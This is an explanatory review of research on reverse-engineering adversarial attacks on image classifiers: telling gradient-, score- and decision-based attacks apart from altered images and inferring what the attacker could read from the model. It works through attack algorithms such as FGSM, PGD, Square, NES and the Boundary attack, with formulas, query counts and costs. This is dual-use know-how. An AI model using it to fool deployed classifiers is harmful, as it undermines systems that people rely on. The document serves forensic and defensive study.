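# Working out from an adversarial attack what the attacker learned about the model

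## The proposal and the terms it needs

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. The standard target is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "horse". An attacker alters the pixel values so slightly that a person still sees the same horse, but the classifier returns "cat". Researchers first described this weakness in 2013. Most of them have since worked on stronger attacks or on models that withstand them, but a smaller number have studied what a defender can work out about the attacker from the altered picture.

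Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Distortion Differences*, propose a practical use for working out what an attacker learned. They sort attacks into three families by what they need from the model. A gradient-based attack needs the model's gradients, which measure how quickly the model's error grows as each pixel value changes. A score-based attack needs the probability the model assigns to each possible label, and a decision-based attack needs only the label. A defender who can tell which family produced an altered image therefore "will know what information has been leaked to the attacker", and can then "modify the model accordingly to prevent further attacks".

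This is a strong claim if taken literally, and Wang and colleagues sometimes make a weaker one. In their abstract, they write that knowing what type of information the attacker holds "can aid" the development of defences. Later, they write that it helps defenders judge the likely impact of an attack and act against the weakness behind it. They do not say which modification would suit which family, and they do not modify a model and attack it again. Their experiments test whether a separate neural network can tell the three families apart, and it mostly can. This is evidence for the starting point of the proposal, but they support the rest only by argument.

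The word "leaked" also covers very different events. An attacker who has the exact gradients of a private model probably has a copy of the model, which is a serious loss. But many services return scores on purpose. In its taxonomy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists "query access" as an attacker capability, meaning that the attacker submits inputs and receives labels or confidence values, for instance from a model that a cloud provider hosts. Nothing has leaked in that case, because the attacker has only used the access that every customer gets.

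### Adversarial examples, perturbations and bounds

The original image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The adversarial example is x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation added to the image. The model's label for x′ must differ from its label for x, and δ must be small, which researchers usually write as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number that measures the size of the whole perturbation, and the perturbation bound ε is the largest size the attacker may use.

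This literature mostly uses two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose an image has four pixels with the values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), and an attacker submits (0.53, 0.17, 0.80, 0.42) in its place. The perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0, 0.02). Its L∞ norm is 0.03, and its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0 + 0.0004), or about 0.047. An L∞ bound of ε = 0.03 would just allow this perturbation. Changing only one pixel, by 0.04, would give a smaller L2 norm (0.04) but break the L∞ bound.

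The difference grows with the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Wang and colleagues set ε at 0.03 for L∞ attacks and at 1.00 for L2 attacks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. On the usual 0 to 255 colour scale, a change of 0.03 is just under 8 steps. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers by 0.03 reaches an L2 norm of about 1.66, well over the L2 bound. An attacker who uses the whole L2 allowance on one number can change it from 0 to 1, its full range. The choice of norm therefore determines much of what a perturbation looks like, which is the main clue to the method that produced it.

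Computing δ requires both x′ and x, but the defender receives only x′. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* that practitioners in general have only the adversarial image after an attack and must estimate the perturbation. Some attacks also have no bound of this kind. A patch attack, for example, changes only one region of the image but doesn't limit the size of the changes.

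### Access, and access to which model

Classifiers learn by reducing a loss, a number that rises as the output moves away from the correct label. The gradient here is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. To calculate it exactly, an attacker needs the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. An attacker can get scores or labels just by querying the model. If a classifier gives a picture 0.70 for horse, 0.20 for cat and 0.10 for dog, a score-based attacker receives all three numbers, while a decision-based attacker receives only the label "horse".

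Security researchers have older terms for how much an attacker knows about a system. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture (the layout of the network) and hyperparameters (the settings the developer chose). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

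Wang and colleagues equate gradient-based attacks with white-box ones and place score-based attacks in a black-box setting. But calculating a gradient requires the model's parameters but not its training data, and NIST classifies an attacker who has the model and its parameters without the training data as grey-box. Calling a gradient-based attack "white-box" therefore suggests that the attacker obtained more information than the attack requires.

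The phrase "the model" can refer to two different models. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, describe an attacker who computes a perturbation on model A and then uses it against model B. This is a transfer attack, in which A is the source model and B, the one the defender runs, is the target model. In a direct attack, the source and target are the same model. The source in a transfer attack may be a substitute that the attacker trained or downloaded, in which case the attacker had full access to the gradients of A even though the owner of B revealed nothing.

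The papers' terms obscure the difference between the source model and the target model. Yao and colleagues use "victim model" for the source model, while Wang and colleagues use it for the model under attack. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the source and target are the same model, so they don't need to ask which model the gradients came from. A real defender cannot assume the two are the same.

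### Detection and identification

Detection means determining whether someone has altered an input, while identification means determining which method they used. Identification can specify the family of methods, the particular algorithm, or the algorithm and its settings, such as ε. Wang and colleagues' proposal needs only the family.

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, insist on the difference between detecting an attack and identifying the algorithm behind it, and explain how identification could fail where detection succeeds. Quite different algorithms might produce similar perturbations. They imagine PGD, a gradient-based attack, and Square, a score-based attack, both run on the same network with an L∞ bound of 8/255. If the two perturbations came out alike, a defender could be certain that an image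 was adversarial but unable to tell how the attacker made it. Identification would be feasible if each algorithm instead found perturbations that the others rarely reach. They ran the experiment because reasoning alone couldn't settle which was the case.

A single network can both detect and identify attacks. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, trained a classifier with one class for unaltered images and others for various attacks at various settings, so that one pass gives detection, attribution and an estimate of the attack's parameters. Wang and colleagues, in their introduction, describe identification as a second step, applied to examples that a detector has already flagged. If the detector wrongly flags an unaltered image and the identifier can only choose among attacks, it will name an attack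 that never took place.

### Other reasons to identify an attack

Much of this research aimed mainly to identify attackers rather than to defend the model. The field takes its name from a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which called for proposals in July 2020. The notice, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), covers attacks on machine-learning models as well as falsified video, audio and text aimed at people. In it, DARPA asks for ways to recover the "toolchain" behind an attack, meaning the tools and processes used to make it, because this "may aid in identifying an adversary". According to the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, the first phase was to produce algorithms that identify toolchains, and the second, large databases of toolchains to support attribution and defence.

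A news report, Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks*, quotes more of the announcement. DARPA hoped for clues to who had launched an attack and why, and for some insight into which defences would work best. Wang and colleagues later proposed something close to this last idea, although DARPA put it more cautiously. The agency also wanted to judge the attacker's skill from the tools used. A slightly modified public tool would point to someone able to modify tools, and an unfamiliar one might point to an adversary with serious resources.

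Nicholson and Emanuele, whose work DARPA funded, were interested in deterrence and say explicitly that they do not aim to defend the model. They argue that it is unclear whether anyone can ever defend neural networks completely, so it is worth asking whether the threat of attribution could deter attackers. The proposal's weakness is that identifying an algorithm does not identify the person who used it. Anyone can download the common attacks in free software packages, so establishing that an image came from PGD hardly narrows the list of suspects. Deterrence would need rarer clues, such as a home-made tool used in several incidents, and a record to match them against. The databases in DARPA's second phase might have supplied that record.

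In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) reach nearly the opposite practical conclusion to Wang and colleagues. They note that defences built into a model usually require a lot of computation and lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They would rather leave the model alone, profile the attacker, and take countermeasures "outside the realm of deep learning". They give no example when they introduce the idea, but closing the account that sent the queries would presumably be one.

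Two other papers say that defence is not their aim. Souri and colleagues write that their methods "are not intended as defensive tools"; they wanted to know whether attacks that obey the same constraints differ in what they do to a network. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) describes the field's main task as "not to develop a better defense" but to classify the threat model correctly. In its experiments, this includes working out which norm bounds the perturbation. The label "reverse engineering of deceptions" now covers other aims too. For instance, *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong and colleagues, 2022) uses it for recovering the perturbation itself.

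Identifying an attack serves a different purpose in each of these projects, so each needs different information. Souri and colleagues only need attacks to differ from one another. Attribution needs fine detail about the tool, but not knowledge of what the attacker learned about the target model. Wang and colleagues' proposal needs only a coarse identification, but it also depends on several further inferences that the other projects don't require. A high score for identifying attacks in any of these papers is therefore not yet evidence that identifying them protects a model.

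*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) is the recent work closest to the proposal. It describes an attacker by their knowledge (what they believe the model to be), capability (which changes they can make) and objective (what they are trying to bring about). The defender searches for a combination of the three that would have produced the observed attacks, then trains the model against that inferred attacker.

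Choi and colleagues also prove that for any attack on a linear model, one whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and any fixed values of two of the three components, some value of the third makes that attack the best available. Suppose, in an example not from their paper, that two attackers want to raise a model's output and may change each of two inputs by at most 0.03. One believes that the weights are 2 and 1, the other that they are 1 and 5. Both add 0.03 to both inputs, so the defender cannot tell from the perturbation which belief an attacker held. Choi and colleagues worked only with linear and polynomial models, so their proof does not settle the matter for deep networks. They also report that a defence can do well even when the inferred attacker differs from the real one. Still, the proof is a reason to be cautious about inferring what an attacker knew from a perturbation.

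### The four steps

The proposal by Wang and colleagues works as stated only if a defender completes four steps, and a mistake in an early step carries over into the later ones.

1. Identify the attack. The defender must name at least its family, working from the adversarial example without the original image, and preferably for attacks that nobody included in the training data.
2. Infer what the attacker obtained. The family is a fact about a method. The defender needs a fact about a person, namely what information that person had, and some argument has to connect the two.
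3. Establish the source model. If the attacker computed the perturbation on a substitute, the gradients or scores came from the substitute, and the target model may have revealed nothing.
4. Change the target model. There must be some change that makes the information useless to the attacker or stops its flow, at a price in accuracy and convenience that the defender can accept. It must also hold up when the attacker, finding one route closed, tries an attack from another family.

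## What each kind of attack reads from the model

The first two steps of the proposal assume that the information an attacker used leaves a trace in the perturbation. In almost every attack, the attacker repeatedly runs a model on a version of the image and uses the result to choose the next version. The three families of attack differ in whether that result is gradients, scores or just a label. But attacks also differ in which image they start from and how they use the result to change the pixels, and these choices can affect the perturbation at least as much as the type of access does.

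### Gradient-based attacks

A gradient-based attacker with a copy of the model can compute the perturbation without sending the defender anything. They run the image through the network to get the output (a forward pass), then work backwards to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every input value (a backward pass). For a CIFAR-10 image, one backward pass gives all 3,072 derivatives.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses them once:

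x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓL the list of derivatives. The sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative. If the earlier four-pixel image, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), has gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.002, −2.0) and ε = 0.03, FGSM gives (0.53, 0.17, 0.83, 0.37). The loss is a thousand times more sensitive to the fourth pixel than to the third, yet both move by 0.03. This makes sense under an L∞ bound, which limits each pixel separately. Under an L2 bound, the best small step is proportional to the gradient, so the fourth pixel would take most of the change.

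An FGSM perturbation under an L∞ bound is easy to recognise because nearly every value in it is +ε or −ε. The exceptions are pixels so close to black or white that a change of ε would take them outside the valid range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α. If a value ends up more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the bound. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, starting from the original image, each value of the perturbation must be one of the seven numbers −0.03, −0.02 and so on up to 0.03. Wang and colleagues plotted the pixel changes in their PGD images and found this kind of pattern, a row of separate bars with many pixels at the limit. Starting PGD from random noise within the bound, a common variant, would blur the bars between the two limits.

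The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) has no fixed bound in its usual L2 form. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

where g measures how far the attack is from succeeding and the constant c sets how much success matters against size. The function g works on the logits, the network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. The attacker follows the gradient of the whole expression over many steps, so the perturbation grows only where growth helps to change the label. With c = 1, Yao and colleagues report, the average L2 norm on CIFAR-10 settles at around 0.33, but it varies from image to image.

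DeepFool also looks for a small perturbation, by geometry. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes f(x) = w · x + b and chooses the label by whether f(x) is above or below zero. The shortest way across the decision boundary, the set of inputs where f(x) = 0, is straight at it:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

If f(x) = 0.5 and w = (3, 4), then δ = (−0.06, −0.08), a step of length 0.1 that ends exactly on the boundary. A deep network isn't linear and has a boundary for every other label, so the attacker treats it as linear around the current image, estimates the distance to each boundary, steps towards the nearest one and repeats. This takes little computation. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes each attack made through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes,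 while C&W needed 16,000 of each.

C&W and DeepFool both look for the smallest change that fools the model, so they might leave similar traces, and Ambati and colleagues found them hard to tell apart. C&W perturbations tend to concentrate on the object in the picture. Wang and colleagues drew a box around the horse in one photograph and found 96.40% of the C&W perturbation inside it, compared with 69.25% for ZOO (a score-based attack) and 79.51% for the Boundary attack (a decision-based one). A sample of 50 photographs showed the same tendency.

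They suggest two causes. First, C&W uses exact gradients, which are largest in the regions that most affect the classifier's output. Second, it starts from the original image, so it never adds noise that it would later have to remove. To check, they changed one factor at a time. When they replaced the exact gradients with estimates, the perturbation grew larger and followed the object less closely. When they kept the exact gradients but started from a random image, noise appeared in the background. Only the first cause depends on what the attacker could read from the model, because an attacker with any level of access can choose the starting point.

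### Score-based attacks that estimate a gradient

A score-based attacker can't run the network backwards, but they can estimate a derivative by nudging one pixel value up and down and comparing the scores that come back:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

In this central difference, f is the loss that the attacker computes from the scores, h is a small number, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. Each value takes two queries. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries, and a PGD attack of 100 steps would take 614,400. An attacker can almost halve these numbers by reusing the score of the unmodified image in place of the score from the downward nudge, but the 100-step attack would still need more than 300,000 queries.

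Estimating a gradient takes many more queries for larger images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated the number in *ZOO* for Inception-v3, a classifier that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. Each image has 268,203 values, so at two queries per value, one gradient takes 536,406 queries. In 2018, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, one gradient would have cost about $1,280.

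Chen and colleagues therefore gave up on measuring the whole gradient. Their attack, ZOO, minimises the same kind of expression as C&W, but estimates the derivatives for a small batch of pixel values, updates those values, and moves on to another batch. They also found ways to try the important pixels first. Wang and colleagues found that ZOO leaves a few scattered bright pixels. The version of C&W with estimated gradients doesn't, so estimated gradients alone don't explain them. ZOO differs from that version mainly in updating a few pixels at a time instead of all of them together, but a classifier could still tell the two attacks' images apart almost every time.

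Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, saved queries by nudging every pixel at once in random directions. They used a method known as natural evolution strategies (NES), which gives the estimate

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [ f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) ]

where each of the n directions uᵢ is a list of random numbers as long as the image, and σ is a small step.

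An example with two pixels shows why this works. Suppose the true gradient is (2, 1), which the attacker doesn't know. In the direction (1, −1) the score rises at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, so this direction contributes 1 × (1, −1) = (1, −1). In the direction (1, 1) the score rises at a rate of 2 + 1 = 3, so this direction contributes 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3). The average of the two contributions is (2, 1), the true gradient.

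This result is exact because there are as many directions as pixels and the two directions are at right angles. With fewer directions, the estimate is poor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that the squared error relative to the true gradient grows as d/b, where d is the number of input values and b is the number of random directions. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy images per estimate, in 25 opposite pairs. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, d/b would be 3,072/25, or about 123. The error would be about 11 times as long as the gradient, and the estimate would typically point about 85 degrees away from it.

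So random directions take fewer queries but give a much worse gradient. It still points slightly the right way on average, which is enough for the attack to work. On Inception-v3, the NES attack made the classifier give a label chosen in advance for 99.2% of test images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 230 steps, and only about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient by central differences. Liu and colleagues note that measuring one value at a time becomes more accurate again if the attacker can make as many queries as there are pixel values.

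In ZO-signSGD, a closely related method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker compares each nudged image with the current one, averages the results over random directions, and moves each pixel by a fixed step according to the sign of the estimate. Here, unlike in FGSM, taking the sign limits the damage from a single bad draw, which can make part of an estimate enormous.

Ilyas and colleagues also step by the sign of the estimated gradient and then project back into the bound, as in PGD. Unless the attacker varies the step size, NES and ZO-signSGD should therefore leave the same row of bars as PGD in a plot of pixel changes, though the pattern across the image should be noisier. The sign step produces the bars, so they are not evidence that the attacker had exact gradients.

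### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate a gradient. It uses random search, which makes a random change to the input, keeps the change if it helps the attack, and otherwise undoes it. The L∞ version works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colours by either +ε or −ε at random.
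2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, add either +2ε or −2ε to the whole square. Then clip the result to the bound.
3. Query the model and compute the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If this number fell, keep the square.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop as soon as the label changes.

The 2ε in step 2 means that a value at −ε either jumps to +ε or, after clipping, stays where it was. This keeps the perturbation at the limit, a choice Andriushchenko and colleagues made because they had observed that successful L∞ perturbations usually end up there. If the first squares cover 5% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, they are 7 pixels wide, since √(0.05 × 32 × 32) is about 7.2. With a budget of 10,000 queries, that share halves after 10 queries and again after 50, 200 and 1,000, by which time the squares are 2 pixels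 wide.

Wang and colleagues saw that the Square attack leaves vertical stripes under a layer of squares, with the stripes nearly hidden when the attack had taken a long time. A histogram of the pixel changes would show two spikes at ±ε, much like FGSM, so only the arrangement in blocks identifies Square. The L2 version leaves a different pattern, because an attacker who enlarges the change in one place has to reduce it in another. The patches in this version are squares with two strong centres of opposite sign that fade towards the edges.

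On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, the Square attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L∞ attack when any wrong label counted as success. It did this even though the attacker uses the model's full list of probabilities only to decide whether the last square helped. The attack still needs those probabilities, because most squares change them without changing the label.

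### Decision-based attacks

For the same reason, an attacker who sees only labels cannot estimate a gradient at the original image. If the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.70, a small change to the image might move it to 0.7003 or 0.6998. An attacker who saw probabilities could use either number, but the label stays "horse" in both cases. All 6,144 queries in the central-difference example would return "horse", so every estimated derivative would be zero. The attacker can learn from labels only near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can flip the label.

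The Boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image on the far side of the model's decision boundary. If any wrong label will do, this image is random noise that the model does not label "horse". If the attacker wants the label "cat", it is a picture of a cat. The attacker then moves the image towards the horse photograph over many rounds, keeping the label wrong.

- Sideways: draw a random direction and move along it, staying at the same distance from the original photograph. Query the model, and go back if the label has become "horse".
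- Inwards: if the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original photograph and query again. Keep this step too if the label stays wrong.

The attacker sets the size of the steps by their success rate. Close up, the boundary should look flat, so about half of all sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the steps are too long, and the attacker shortens them. The inward steps shrink as the walk nears the photograph, and the walk ends when they are nearly zero.

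The result is as good as that of a gradient-based attack. On CIFAR-10, the median squared size of the perturbation was slightly smaller than for C&W or DeepFool. But the attack needed many more queries. On ResNet-50 it used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while C&W used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop after far fewer queries.

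Ilyas and colleagues give a cleaner comparison of how much each kind of answer helps an attacker, because they attacked the same classifier with related methods and the same bound of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores and 49,624 with only the top label and its score. With only the top label, it took 2.7 million, over 200 times as many as with all the scores, and the success rate fell to 90%. They ran the label-only attack on 100 images rather than 1,000, but sampling error can hardly explain a gap this large. At Clarifai's price, attacking one picture would cost about $22 with all the scores and about $6,500 with only the top label.

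Their label-only method needs extra queries to replace the missing score. It adds random noise to the current image 50 times and records how highly the model ranks the wanted label each time. If the label still ranks highly in most of the noisy copies, the image is well inside the region for that label, and if it rarely does, the boundary is close. This gives a usable substitute for a score, but it takes 50 queries instead of one, so an NES estimate over 50 images takes 2,500.

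Later attacks need fewer queries. In *Sign-OPT* (2019), the attacker picks a direction away from the original image and measures how far along it the label changes. To test a slightly different direction, they send one image at the same distance. If the label there is already wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. Each query gives only the sign of the change in distance, and the attacker combines the signs from many random directions to decide where to turn. Despite its similar name, ZO-signSGD needs scores. *ADBA* (2024) saves more queries by never measuring the distance exactly. To compare two directions, the attacker only needs to find a distance at which one fools the model and the other doesn't.

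HopSkipJump, another decision-based attack, alternates between finding the decision boundary by binary search and using labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to it. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both estimate a kind of gradient, though neither attacker receives one from the model. Many other attacks outside the gradient-based family also follow estimated gradients, so "gradient-based" has to mean that the attacker can compute the model's gradients.

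The Boundary attack usually leaves faint noise over the whole picture, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the random start and the random walk. Ambati and colleagues likewise found that the attack does not always leave a specific pattern. The amount of noise may depend partly on when the attacker stops. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image until it converged, the perturbations settled into basically two patterns. If that is typical, the shape of the model's boundary determines most of the final perturbation, and much of the random noise comes from stopping the walk early, which an attacker paying for each query would have good reason to do.

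Exact gradients don't necessarily lead an attack to concentrate its changes on the object. Wang and colleagues took the largest tenth of the pixel changes in PGD and HopSkipJump images and measured how many fell inside a box around the object. The average was 50.37% for PGD, which has the true gradient, and 60.38% for HopSkipJump, which has only labels. This is probably because PGD's sign step changes an irrelevant background pixel by as much as an important one. HopSkipJump has no such step, and the distribution of its pixel changes is a smooth bell shape instead of bars.

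### Attacks as answers to yes/no questions

Ambati and colleagues offer a more flexible way of describing attacks than three families. They treat an attack as a function A({φ}, {ψ}) of two sets of choices. The set ψ contains numbers, such as the perturbation bound. The set φ contains design choices, and they specify three as examples:

- φ₁: does the attack use the model's gradients?
- φ₂: does it use the scores that a black-box model returns?
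- φ₃: does one perturbation work for many images?

Each answer defines a family of attacks. The "yes" and "no" families for the same question can't overlap, but families from different questions may. The answers are yes, no, no for PGD; no, yes, no for Square; and no, no, no for the Boundary attack.

Ambati and colleagues' definition of decision-based attacks needs one correction. It covers every attack for which the answer to φ₂, the question about scores, is no, so it wrongly includes PGD. The question about scores only distinguishes between attacks that don't use gradients.

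Ambati and colleagues also drop the scheme when they build their dataset, which has three families (gradient-based, decision-based and universal) and no score-based attacks. A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools the model on most images an attacker adds it to. Attackers usually make one by going through a set of images, computing gradients and adding to the same δ, so Ambati and colleagues mark both of their universal attacks as white-box. The answer to both φ₁ and φ₃ is yes for these perturbations, but a classifier trained on the dataset has to label them either gradient-based or universal.

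A universal perturbation doesn't have to come from gradients either. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) includes experiments that make universal perturbations from score queries alone. "Universal" describes how widely a perturbation works, so the label doesn't show what its maker could read from the model. Someone who adds a finished perturbation to a new picture needs nothing from the model.

AutoAttack doesn't fit for a different reason. It is a fixed sequence of four attacks, three that use gradients and then Square, which uses scores. The attacker runs them in order until one succeeds. Yao and colleagues list it as both gradient-based and query-based, while Wang and colleagues count it as gradient-based but acknowledge that it also uses scores. Calling the software gradient-based is fair, since nobody can run the whole sequence without gradients, but the label doesn't fit every image it produces. If the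 first attack succeeds, Square never runs, and the perturbation is purely gradient-based. If all three gradient attacks fail and Square succeeds, the final perturbation comes from a score-based attack, even though the attacker had access to the gradients.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify transfer attacks, in which the gradients may come from a substitute model. Brendel and colleagues make them a fourth family. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) counts them as decision-based attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues treat having a substitute as extra knowledge for the attacker. They also mention a hybrid attack that uses a substitute's gradients to narrow down the directions worth testing, then tests them by querying the target for scores.

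The third column of the table below lists the minimum an attacker needs to read from the model for each attack. Someone who has the parameters can also compute scores and labels, so they could run any of these attacks.

| Family | Information needed | Least access that supplies it | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (FGSM, PGD, C&W, DeepFool) | Derivative of the loss for every input value | The parameters of the source model | FGSM: nearly all values at ±ε. PGD: a few evenly spaced values. C&W: small changes concentrated on the object. DeepFool: small changes, easily confused with C&W |
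| Score-based (ZOO, NES, ZO-signSGD, Square) | Probabilities or other scores for chosen inputs | Queries that return scores; for some attacks, the top label's score is enough | ZOO: scattered bright pixels. NES and ZO-signSGD: probably PGD-like values in a noisier pattern. Square (L∞): stripes and squares at ±ε |
| Decision-based (Boundary, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump) | The label for chosen inputs | Queries that return only a label | Boundary: faint noise across the image. HopSkipJump: changes of many sizes, without PGD's bars |
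| Universal (cuts across the families) | Gradients or scores, over many images | Queries that return scores; none to reuse a finished perturbation | The same pattern on every image |
| Ensemble (AutoAttack) | Gradients, and scores if the gradient attacks fail | The parameters of the source model | That of whichever attack succeeded |

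## Identifying the attack from the altered image

Researchers train a network to classify altered images by the attack that produced them. They make adversarial examples with several known attacks and label each one with the attack used. The main difficulty is that nearly all the evidence is in the perturbation, which is tiny compared with the original image.

### Separating the perturbation from the picture

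Souri and colleagues measured how much the underlying picture makes an attack harder to identify. They attacked CIFAR-10 photographs with PGD, DeepFool, a patch attack and two versions of C&W that use different norms, computing the perturbations on four networks and varying settings such as ε. They then trained a network to sort images into six classes, one for each attack and one for unaltered images. From the images alone, it chose the right class 57.5% of the time. When they gave a second network the true perturbation alongside each image, accuracy rose to 94.2%.

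Part of this gap is artificial, because the true perturbation of an unaltered image is zero everywhere, which makes that class easy to identify. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 12.0% to 100%. But most of the attacks also became much easier to recognise. Accuracy on DeepFool, for example, rose from 56.2% to 99.9%.

Nicholson and Emanuele found a similar gap with 17 classes of attack. They attacked a single network, ResNet50, on Imagenette, a ten-label version of ImageNet, using FGSM, Square and two versions of PGD, each at four values of ε. The seventeenth class was a universal patch, a small printed-looking square that works on many images. A classifier trained on the true perturbations identified the class 99.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Trained on the altered images, it averaged 54.84%, with a standard deviation of 15.62 points over four training runs.

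The 99.4% accuracy also shows that PGD and Square leave distinguishable perturbations, since at most 0.6% of predictions could have confused the two.

Without the original image, a defender can only estimate it and subtract the estimate x̂ from the adversarial example:

δ̂ = x′ − x̂ = δ + (x − x̂)

The second form shows that any error in the reconstructed image carries over directly into the estimated perturbation. Suppose the true perturbation of the four-pixel image from earlier is (0.03, −0.03, 0, 0.02), and the defender reconstructs the first pixel as 0.51 when it was really 0.50. Nobody would notice this 2% error in a photograph, but it reduces the estimated change to that pixel from 0.03 to 0.02, a third less than the true value.

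An explicit estimate isn't strictly necessary, since a deep network can learn to filter out some of the picture. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) trained a small network directly on altered images to distinguish FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. On CIFAR-10, the network was right 50% to 78% of the time, depending on the norm and the network under attack, while guessing would give 33%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the range was 66% to 100%. The highest scores came when the L∞ versions of FGSM and DeepFool were used alongside C&W in its usual L2 form. The digits' plain backgrounds may have helped, but they can't fully explain the higher scores, because the L2 versions were about as hard to tell apart on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

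These scores may partly reflect the size of the perturbation. In the L2 test on CIFAR-10, Dotter and colleagues' network recognised 97% to 99% of FGSM images, but it often confused C&W and DeepFool, which both look for the smallest change that works. They tried to rule out size by comparing only perturbations of similar magnitude, but this left some attacks with far more images than others, and they could draw no firm conclusion. If a network relies on size, it has learned the usual settings of an attack, and an attacker can choose a different size without switching attacks or needing any other access.

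Nicholson and Emanuele looked for two similar shortcuts. They plotted two measures of image quality for every altered image and saw no obvious clusters by attack. They also checked whether each attack pushes a given kind of picture towards a wrong label specific to that attack. PGD and Square mostly produced the same wrong labels, which suggests that the labels depend on the model under attack. Neither check is conclusive, but together they make it more likely that the classifiers used the pattern of the perturbation.

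### Three ways to estimate the perturbation

Souri and colleagues' method, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning (REDRL), uses two networks. The first, the reconstructor, estimates the original image from the altered one. The defender subtracts this estimate from the altered image to get the residual, then gives both the residual and the altered image to the second network, which identifies the attack.

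Both networks train together. During training, Souri and colleagues have the original images, so they can score the reconstructor on four losses:

1. **Pixels.** The repainted picture should match the original pixel by pixel. The loss is the absolute difference between them.
2. **Features.** The two pictures should also look alike to a network trained on ImageNet. This loss compares the network's internal responses to each picture, taken from a middle layer.
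3. **Label.** An image classifier trained on unaltered photographs should give the repainted picture the label it gave the original. This penalises a reconstruction that looks right but still contains enough of the perturbation to fool a classifier.
4. **Attack.** The second network should be able to name the attack from the residual and the altered image.

The total loss is the attack loss plus the label loss, 0.01 times the pixel loss and 0.1 times the feature loss. The reconstructor has no direct connection from its input to its output, because the perturbation could pass through one unchanged and would then cancel out in the subtraction.

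On CIFAR-10, REDRL reaches 94.2% accuracy, the same as with the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels and slightly larger pictures, it reaches 85.5%, compared with 59.4% from the images alone and 95.7% with the true perturbation. Without the feature and label losses, the simplest version reaches 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Most of the improvement therefore comes from subtracting a learned reconstruction, and the two extra losses add 3.6 points on each dataset.

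Most of REDRL's errors on Tiny ImageNet involve three attacks. It recognises only 75.3% of DeepFool images, 66.3% of L2 C&W images and 57.7% of L∞ C&W images, but at least 99.6% of PGD, patch and unaltered images. Souri and colleagues think the label loss helps less on Tiny ImageNet because their image classifiers correctly label only 65% to 68% of its unaltered images, compared with 94% to 96% for CIFAR-10.

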